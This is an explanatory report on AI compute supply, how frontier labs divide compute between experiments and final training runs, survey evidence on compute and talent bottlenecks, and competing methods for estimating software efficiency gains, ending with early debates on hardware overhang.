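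After that, the developers' compute could grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress could still continue without it, since the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat.

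### Why more time makes capacity easier to buy

At the start of 2026, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide, and nearly all of it was already reserved. A developer that wanted the equivalent of another million would have needed 6% of that total. Offering more money would have pushed up rents and moved chips from other customers to the developer, but added almost nothing to the total. Anthropic expanded this way in May, when it rented SpaceX's Colossus 1, which was already running.

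If the world's stock of AI chips triples each year, it will grow by the equivalent of 32 million H100s in 2026 and 96 million in 2027. A developer that can wait until the end of 2026 needs about 3% of the chips added by then, and one that can wait until the end of 2027 needs less than 1%. Two years is also long enough for a developer to pay for new data centres of its own. Chip-packaging plants take longer to build, so an order placed today can do little to raise the world's total chip output before about 2029.

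## What research uses compute for, and when a shortage slows it

New data centres take years to build, so a frontier developer has to divide the chips it already has among customers, final training runs and experiments. How much a shortage slows research depends on what the experiments need chips for and how much of their time researchers spend waiting for chips.

### The path of one idea

Suppose a researcher thinks a change to a model's architecture would save a tenth of the compute needed to train it. She writes the code and trains two tiny models, one with the change and one without. If the changed model does better, she repeats the test with other settings and random starting values, because a small difference can be luck. Then she tries larger models, since the saving may shrink as models grow. If the saving holds, her employer combines the change with other promising ones in a trial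 run, often called a derisking run, and then uses it in the run that produces the released model.

The sizes in this table are invented. The costs assume H100s running at 30% of their peak speed and renting for $3 an hour.

| Step | Runs | GPU-hours in total | Cost | Time for the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 2 of 10^19 FLOP | 19 | $56 | 1.2 hours on 8 GPUs |
| Repeats | 20 of 10^19 FLOP | 187 | $560 | 1.2 hours on 8 GPUs |
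| Growing sizes | 2 each of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP | 20,800 | $62,000 | 37 hours on 256 GPUs |
| Rehearsal | 1 of 10^24 FLOP | 936,000 | $2.8 million | 9.5 days on 4,096 GPUs |
| Final run | 1 of 10^26 FLOP | 94 million | $281 million | 78 days on 50,000 GPUs |

Small tests cost little. A developer could put 1,000 ideas through the first test and the repeats for about $620,000, less than a quarter of what one rehearsal costs. If experiments take up most of a developer's research compute, the large ones must use nearly all of it.

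### Where the researcher waits

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes ideas, code and compute as depending on each other, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running. Which of the three is in short supply changes as research progresses.

At the start of a project, writing code causes most of the delay. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that coding time typically limits small experiments. Suppose a researcher needs 16 hours to write the code, one hour to run the test and seven to analyse the result. If an AI agent cuts the coding to two hours, the whole cycle falls from 24 hours to 10.

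The same agent barely shortens a rehearsal. A cycle with 16 hours of coding, five days in the queue, ten days of running and 24 hours of analysis takes 400 hours, and cutting the coding to two hours only reduces that to 386. Bugs also waste less time here, because researchers have usually found most of them at smaller sizes.

More chips would remove the five days in the queue, but they would shorten the ten-day run only up to a point, because training steps have to follow one another. Renting more hardware therefore cannot eliminate all of what researchers call waiting for compute.

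Researchers cannot always replace a large test with many small ones. One of Forethought's interviewees cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that dropped every idea that failed on a small model might therefore have dropped this one.

Judgement matters most when researchers choose which of many ideas to test and when managers decide which changes are safe to include in the final run. A mistake in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to forgive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that frontier developers may stick to proven methods for this reason, while developers with less compute take more risks on methods that could save a lot of it. A good idea may also have to wait months for the next final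 run, even if chips are available.

### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to final training runs. This is consistent with the pattern above, but the estimate combines two uncertain numbers.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it relies on projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be about 8%.

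Epoch AI made its own estimate of what the final runs cost. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, which would still be only 24% of spending on research compute. Final runs were therefore very probably a minority of that spending, though the estimate of "a tenth" could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

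Some of the rest paid for training data and for models that OpenAI never released, rather than for experiments in the narrow sense. The estimate excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, but that spending was for inference and doesn't affect the research share.

The estimate is also old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than seven times its 2024 total. OpenAI may well divide that money differently.

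In theory, a developer that copies other companies' methods should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu tested this with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose final runs took about 23% and 12% of research compute spending. MiniMax's higher share fits the theory, but Z.ai's doesn't. Much of the gap between them comes from MiniMax's family of video models. Excluding the final runs for those models would bring MiniMax's share down to about 12% too, though that calculation understates the share. Three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, both followers spent most of their research compute budget on work other than final runs, so knowing that a method works elsewhere evidently does not remove the need to test it.

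### Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026

Anthropic's prospectus gives a much newer breakdown. Most of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in those six months went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Over six months, compute for research cost at least $4.5 billion, and compute for serving customers cost less than $3 billion. The research amount is more than the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models in all of 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

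The prospectus figure is more reliable than the one for OpenAI, because it comes from a regulatory filing rather than leaked projections. But research and development presumably includes final training runs, so "most" here can't be compared with the 90% of OpenAI's research compute that went to uses other than final training runs. The customers' share is also an estimate, because chips can move between research and customers, and someone has to decide how to assign the cost of idle hours. Since Anthropic's contracts differ in price, the split in spending also doesn't directly show the split in computing power.

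### One week in July

Anthropic has also measured how it divides its research compute. In September 2026 it published figures for 13 to 20 July, as one of three measurements meant to let outsiders follow the pace of AI development. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

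During that week, safety research used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development. Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), it is the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it is safety's share within AI-driven research. EconoTimes' reading seems more likely because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require knowing how much they use now.

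The 6% figure is conservative because Anthropic excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful uses. Anthropic also says that safety research often needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute understates its share of effort. The figure also covers a single week, which may not be typical. If a large training run started the next week, safety's share would fall even if safety work continued unchanged.

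Neither percentage separates experiments from final runs. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI and the figures for the two Chinese companies, though old, remain the better evidence on that split.

### What researchers say

Budgets show where the chips went, but not whether anyone was short of them. Several groups have asked researchers directly.

The largest of these surveys, published in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*, covered more than 400 AI researchers. Musser and colleagues conducted it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Talent was also the higher priority for extra funding and more often limited which projects respondents took on. Musser and colleagues concluded that compute was not the main constraint for most AI researchers.

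Forethought's interviews suggest the opposite. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies of each colleague joined the company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Research labour would increase 900-fold, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual pace. Most of the five said the time needed to run experiments would then be the main limit. They guessed AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were.

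The question largely determines this answer. A restaurant that hired 900 times as many cooks would run short of stoves, even if it had been short of cooks the week before. In the interviews, only one researcher commented directly on conditions in 2024, saying that compute already limited experiments because a backlog of them was waiting to run.

The interviewees also named work that needs little compute. One said that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, is limited more by talent than by compute. Another pointed out that robotics is short of data from the physical world. Forethought found its interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

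In 2024, David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI about which tasks make up their work and when AI might take them over. They generally expected AI to take over coding and debugging first. Owen did not set out to rank talent against compute, but his interviews suggest how which of the two limits research more might change. Once code takes less work to write, researchers can prepare more tests, and the capacity to run or judge those tests becomes the constraint.

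This seems to have happened at Anthropic. Using Epoch AI's scale of automation, the company estimated that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading about 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Metr's November study found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The study includes staff comments, and Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Barlark's articles are machine-written, and the comment is one person's view, but it matches what Owen's interviewees expected. The answers from 2023 and 2024 are also a poor guide to the present, because people still wrote most of the code then.

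### Why university researchers may answer differently

People tend to choose projects that fit the machines they have, so university researchers may not complain about lacking compute more than researchers at frontier companies do, even though they have far less of it.

A professor with eight H100s has 1,344 GPU-hours a week, enough for a first test of about 70 ideas. On that machine, the pair of 10^22 FLOP runs in the table would take 14 weeks, and the rehearsal would take more than 13 years. She would choose a question that doesn't need the rehearsal instead of queuing it. If a survey then asked what limited her project, she might truthfully answer that it was a lack of good students more than a lack of chips.

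An engineer at a frontier company cannot choose as freely, because the employer needs to know whether a method works at the size of its next model. Researchers who most want to work at that size also have a reason to leave universities, so surveys of academics miss some of the people most likely to complain about a lack of compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, and few universities can match that. Universities may therefore be short of talent even when companies find talent easier to get than chips.

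The CSET and Forethought results are compatible. In 2023, most AI researchers may have needed colleagues more than chips, while a few hundred people working on the largest models needed chips. Frontier progress depends mainly on this smaller group, which a survey of the whole field can easily miss.

### Signs of a real hardware limit

A queue of experiments is the most obvious sign of a compute shortage, but a team can have a queue and fully used chips even when compute is plentiful. A reader's comment in the newsletter ChinaTalk describes research teams that receive a fixed compute budget and always queue enough experiments to keep nearly every chip busy. The comment is weak evidence about any particular company, but the practice is sensible. Chips already paid for cost little more to run than to leave idle, so even a doubtful experiment is worth starting.

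A growing queue of experiments is a more informative sign of a compute shortage. Suppose a team has 100,000 GPU-hours a week, and each of its 50 researchers prepares tests that need 1,500 GPU-hours. They use 75% of the budget and nobody waits long. If coding agents let each researcher prepare twice as many tests, weekly demand rises to 150,000 GPU-hours. With the same number of chips, the backlog then grows by 50,000 GPU-hours every week.

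Whether a compute shortage slows research depends on which ideas go untested. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and one suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies run anyway. If they are right, a company with good judgement can leave thousands of ideas untested and lose little. The ideas that matter here are those that have passed small tests but cannot get a large one. An idea that nobody has had time to code suggests a shortage of labour rather than compute.

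A manager could find out how much teams value compute by letting each one choose between more chips and more staff for the same money. Teams should have to give up staff to get chips, because teams that pay nothing for chips will always ask for more. If most teams would still choose chips at twice the current rent, compute is worth much more to them than its current price.

The remaining sign of a shortage is internal rationing, which can mean taking chips from research to serve customers or refusing large tests that a team's managers already support. One ChinaTalk contributor says that more compute for research leaves less for customers, but a reader replies that companies do not move chips between the two so readily.

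Anthropic's accounts suggest that it gave up large sales by using compute for research. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or more than $5 for every dollar of compute that served customers. The company also said it had too little compute to meet demand. If it could have sold more at a similar rate, each dollar of compute it kept for research cost it several dollars in lost sales. That would mean its managers valued research compute well above its rental price, and that compute was a binding constraint. The lost sales may have been smaller, since the next customer may have paid less than the average and some research chips may be unsuitable for serving customers. Even so, Anthropic would not have had to choose between research and sales if it had spare hardware.

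The opening of a large new cluster gives the clearest evidence of whether hardware was the limit. If it was, researchers should be able to run large tests of promising ideas that had been stuck within weeks of the opening, and a good share of those ideas should end up in the next model. If the new chips are fully used just as quickly but the extra experiments seldom lead to anything, researchers were short of good ideas, and the queue for chips had hidden that shortage.

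## How software progress is measured

An idea that passes its tests and enters the next model often saves compute, and researchers use that saving to measure software progress. The formula for effective compute is

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

with software efficiency set to 1 in a base year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP with methods eight times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

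Many studies report a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. It converts to a yearly factor as follows:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. Over five years, it grows by a factor of about 181, compared with about 13 if the halving time is 16 months.

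### Comparing models at a fixed score

The most direct method is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the compute they needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition. According to Epoch AI, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. That means the compute needed halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

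The estimated rate of software progress depends heavily on the score chosen as the target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. It might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes the saving look enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu showed in 2022 that the choice of target alone can change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten.

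Frontier language models cost too much for outsiders to retrain, so researchers plot the training compute of published models with similar scores against their release dates, often with only a handful of models on each line. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold, in a year, and Ho doubts that this reflects real software progress.

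### Fitting a scaling law to models from different years

A statistical model can use all the available results at once. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error, called its loss, to the resources used in training. (Perplexity is the same error on a different scale.) Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the equation describes the rest. In simplified form,

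avoidable loss = a ÷ (physical compute × g^years)^b

where g is the yearly factor for software, and a and b are constants. Models from the same year with different amounts of compute show how much compute helps, which gives b. Models from different years with similar compute then give g. This invented example has one of each comparison:

| Year | Training compute | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 unit | 0.80 |
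| 2020 | 100 units | 0.40 |
| 2023 | 1 unit | 0.50 |

With 2020 methods, 100 times the compute halves the avoidable loss, so cutting it from 0.80 to 0.50 would have taken about 23 times the compute. The 2023 model reached 0.50 with the same compute, so software became about 23 times as efficient in three years, a factor of about 2.8 per year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a more detailed version to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured how well each model predicted two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. They estimated that the required compute halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version gives the same estimate but a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is much wider even though a 90% interval should be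 narrower than a 95% one. Over a year, that interval means the required compute fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 64.

Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier used the same approach on about a hundred image-recognition models. They found a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

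Suppose a laboratory trains a fourth model in 2023 with 100 units of compute. Its avoidable loss is 0.25, which is 0.55 lower than that of the first model in the table. How much of that reduction is due to hardware?

The share of credit for each improvement depends on which comes first. Adding the compute first lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.40, and the better software then lowers it to 0.25, so compute accounts for 0.40 of the fall. Adding the software first lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.50, and the compute then lowers it to 0.25, so compute accounts for only 0.25. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages the credit over every possible order. By this measure, compute accounts for 0.325, or 59% of the fall, and software for 41%.

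For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu credited about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets. Compute's share is higher for language models, at 60% to 95% of the gains, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the 2024 study. These shares depend on which models researchers compare. For example, if two models were trained with equal compute, researchers would attribute any gain between them entirely to software.

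### Estimates for recent models

Newer studies mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho's review covers three from 2025: one by Ho and other colleagues, one by Scher, and the time-horizon study by Whitfill and colleagues. The last column of the table applies the simpler logarithmic split from the first section, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

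| Study | Software gain per year | Reported range | Hardware's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8× | 1.5–64× | 61% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2–40× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2–50× | 47% |
| Scher (2025) | 16× | 2–200× | 37% |

Scher's range is around his overall guess of 20-fold, while the median of his results is 16-fold. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues also tried two other methods, which gave 10-fold and 20-fold. So even within one study, the choice of method can change whether hardware or software appears to have contributed more.

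Ho's best guess, the tenfold figure cited in the first section, includes an allowance for training methods that these studies mostly miss. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks a several-fold gain each year is likely, because different approaches give at least that rate. One simple comparison gives a lower rate than his best guess, two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a general-knowledge benchmark.

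The higher estimates partly measure how fast developers catch up with a capability others have already reached. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the yearly falls at three capability levels ranged from 16- to 26-fold. Catching up can be easier than reaching a new level, since followers can copy methods or train on the leader's output. A high catch-up rate therefore doesn't show that the leader could have made the same progress without more hardware.

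### Why falling prices measure something else

Other studies follow the price of running a model. Roughly,

price of a task = tokens × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup

This formula doesn't include training compute, which can rise even as the cost of running a model falls. Suppose a developer replaces a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model that scores the same because it was trained on 50 trillion. At about six operations per parameter per token, training the smaller model takes 2.5 times as much compute. But it needs only a tenth as many operations to produce each token, so running it costs about a tenth as much.

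Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the same trend as a 47% fall per quarter since 2023.

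Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a capability can briefly charge extra for it, in which case part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin. One reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors pay for some of the decline. But a constant subsidy would lower prices without changing how fast they fall, so subsidies could explain most of a 13-fold yearly fall only if they kept growing enormously.

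Hardware, competition and software each contribute to falling prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate their effects in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token price available between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast this cost fell at a fixed score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

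| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software tasks) | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

The software benchmark had only 13 observations, and its interval allows for no fall at all.

To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the estimate with open-weight models. Anyone can download and serve these, so competition should keep their price close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, their price fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, which leaves a factor of 3.2 for software. Competition accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.15 in the 5.3-fold total.

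That threefold gain depends on which models the sample includes. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the GPQA price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. After they adjusted for hardware, the factor was 0.85, meaning software became slightly less efficient. They prefer the narrower sample because a buyer who cares only about score and price would choose from it, but companies also design models for speed and other tasks.

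An earlier study, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two studies' results to what each measured. Reasoning models use many more tokens per question, so an answer can become more expensive while each token becomes cheaper. The newer study also covers a later period and nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

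*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that estimates of how fast AI prices fall depend heavily on the method used. Posted prices for the same models fell by about 10% a year, but quality-adjusted prices fell by about 50% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the yearly price trend by a factor of about 1.6.

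The cost of running the best available model on Gundlach and colleagues' benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. With running cost held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Running a model as capable as last year's is becoming much cheaper, but a frontier developer using its newest model for research may still need more hardware every year.

A 13-fold fall in price shouldn't be used as software efficiency in the effective-compute formula, because it already includes cheaper hardware. Multiplying it by the growth in compute could count some of the hardware gains twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids this by using the adjusted 3.2-fold figure, to which it gives half the weight in a pool of four estimates. The paper treats efficiency in running models as the ideal measure and notes that it has grown about as fast as efficiency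 in training them. But both estimates are uncertain and measure different quantities, so they could agree by chance.

### When labs differ in the quality of their software

The statistical studies often assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could substantially raise or lower one of Ho's estimates, with growth perhaps nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially "devastating".

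If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation underestimates software progress because it counts some of the gains from those methods as gains from compute. It overestimates software progress if laboratories with less compute have found better methods to make up for it. Adding more models to the data would not solve this problem unless researchers could also measure how good each laboratory's methods were.

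### Better data and borrowed compute

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At a tenfold improvement per year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in that time, yet the two models' architectures are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data. He cites Beren Millidge, who argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and AI-written text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do.

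Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as part of software progress. That is reasonable for estimating how much compute a training run needs, but misleading if readers take the result as a measure of new algorithms. Companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a developer may be able to improve its models by paying more for people to write and check that data, without more chips or new ideas from its researchers.

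Estimates of software progress can overstate the compute saved when a model generates the training data. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold gain. But training both models took 3% more compute than training the teacher alone, and most estimates count only the student's training. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability, but not the compute needed to reach it for the first time.

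### Training that prediction error does not capture

A model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it by post-training, for example with people's ratings of its answers or with problems whose solutions a computer can check. Post-training can make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of Wikipedia articles, so the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues leaves these gains out.

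Post-training taught early reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that these models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Researchers outside the developers cannot turn such results into a reliable yearly rate because too little data on post-training compute is public. Anthropic has put the gain from post-training at threefold a year, but called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

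Benchmarks capture the effects of post-training, but developers can train models to do well on the tests. If a model improves more on a benchmark than in real use, the measured software progress is too high. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, since models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Byrnes's critique and the replies

Three well-known figures seem to agree: Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time, the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*, and Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the agreement means little because the figures measure different things. He says he has never trained a language model and is "not remotely an expert", but his essay drew detailed replies from people who know the evidence well.

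He considers the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, a major advance, along with a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Other improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably added less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies mainly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tested individual innovations in small experiments.

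One reader replied that the experiments had covered only six of more than 40 innovations, and that one of those omitted, the Muon training method, roughly doubles efficiency. A member of the research team answered that they had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. Byrnes first estimated the gain at three- to fivefold and raised it to tenfold after such comments, so his estimate is also uncertain.

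Amodei's figure of fourfold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes does not believe. The figure may also include gains already counted as increases in training compute. Suppose a developer's chips run at 60% of peak speed. The developer buys more chips, communication between them lowers this to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold software gain, but estimates of training compute already include it because they count the operations the chips actually performed. Readers objected that Amodei was describing 2025, not the previous seven years. This weakens the seven-year calculation but not the point about double counting.

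Another reader showed that chip utilization has changed little. Large training runs reached 30% of peak speed in 2019 and 38% to 55% from 2022 on. Much engineering has therefore gone into keeping utilization steady as clusters grew, and this work adds almost nothing to measured software efficiency.

The dispute over prices was about distillation, which Byrnes considers the main reason they fall threefold each year. A reader argued that distillation should give only a one-time gain, because once every small model learns from a large one, small models can improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that as teachers improve, smaller students can reach the same score. A 40-billion-parameter student with a new teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter student with an older one, and would cost much less to run. The reader largely accepted this. If Byrnes is right, some of the fall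 in prices depends on developers continuing to train larger models, and therefore on hardware.

People also disagree about how to interpret comparisons between real models. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two 2023 model families on a benchmark of everyday reasoning using about a tenth of their compute. One reader took this as evidence of a large efficiency gain without distillation. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so data could explain the result equally well. Gopher is also the older model, which makes this an odd example of progress over time.

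As a check on his account, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests this breakdown:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data)

Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. The individual factors are guesses, but the total comes from known costs. This suggests that the cost of reproducing GPT-2's abilities has fallen more slowly than most estimates for recent models would imply, though progress may have been faster for larger models or in later years.

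Byrnes also argues that the 8-month halving time is largely an artefact of gains that grow with scale. A reader replied that the data include models of many sizes from different years, so the equation should in principle separate the effects of new methods from those of larger scale, though the results are very noisy. Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, now thinks scale probably accounts for a large share of the measured gains.

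## The argument that software sets the pace, and whether its gains need large hardware

Ho now thinks that much of the measured progress in software came from scale. If so, better methods may produce their full gains only on large hardware, which would weaken the argument that software sets the pace of AI research.

The argument is that chips alone cannot keep a developer ahead for long, because any rival with enough money can rent the same ones. A better method is harder to buy, and it gets more work out of every chip the developer already has. Halving the compute a laboratory needs is worth as much as doubling the number of chips it rents, yet a small team might find a way to do it for a few million dollars in salaries.

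The argument is partly too simple. Nobody can rent 100,000 connected chips at short notice, and better methods may not keep a developer ahead for long because they leak to rivals. But the argument depends most on the claim that a better method multiplies what a developer can do with any amount of hardware. If a method saves the same share of compute in small runs as in large ones, a laboratory with good ideas and few chips can make real progress. If it saves much only in very large runs, the laboratory also needs many chips.

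### Early claims that computers were fast enough

At the end of 2009, Shane Legg reviewed the growth of supercomputers in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* and concluded that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" for human-level AI. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, added that faster computers would still help people search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

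The most powerful of the partly built machines Legg mentioned was designed to do 20 million billion operations a second. At full speed, it would take nearly 800 years to do the 5×10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. Someone may still find algorithms that need far less computation, so this doesn't refute Legg, but the methods that succeeded needed much more hardware than existed in 2009.

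By 2014 the claim had extended to rented computing. *Intelligence Too Big for a Single Machine* (Liarokapis, 2014) described how AI had relied on supercomputers until recently, but could now draw computing power as needed from distant data centres. The post gave equal weight to better software and the growth of data.

Shulman and Sandberg examined a popular argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI before 2060, because the software would follow within about two decades. Sandberg summarized their doubts about it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be run one after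 another.

If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing idea. The result is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. Suppose the first human-level program needs 10,000 chips. A developer with 20,000 chips could run two copies at once, while a developer with 10 million could run 1,000. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would either come early and then improve only as fast as hardware grew, or come late and improve very suddenly.

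The world has millions of AI chips, but customers have reserved nearly all of them. A developer with such a program would have to outbid those customers, so the overhang is smaller in practice than the number of chips suggests.

Some people claimed early on that software had already contributed more than hardware. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, the US president's science advisers wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. In most of the evidence that Grace (2013) collected for *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, however, gains from algorithms were only 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and they came in small, fairly regular steps.

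Her six fields, as MIRI, the institute that published the study, lists them, were:

- programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold
- chess and Go
- physics simulations
- factoring large numbers
- mixed integer programming, a method for problems such as scheduling
- some forms of machine learning

Even Grace's range may be too high for computing as a whole. AI Impacts notes that mixed integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much, and that progress on other optimization problems had been less consistent. Progress in machine learning was slowing in 2013 but has sped up since.

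Gains from algorithms and hardware may also have been similar in size because better hardware helped produce the gains from algorithms. Faster computers let programmers test more algorithms and use ones that were previously too slow. In that case, some of the gain that Grace credited to algorithms depended on hardware.

### The Bitter Lesson

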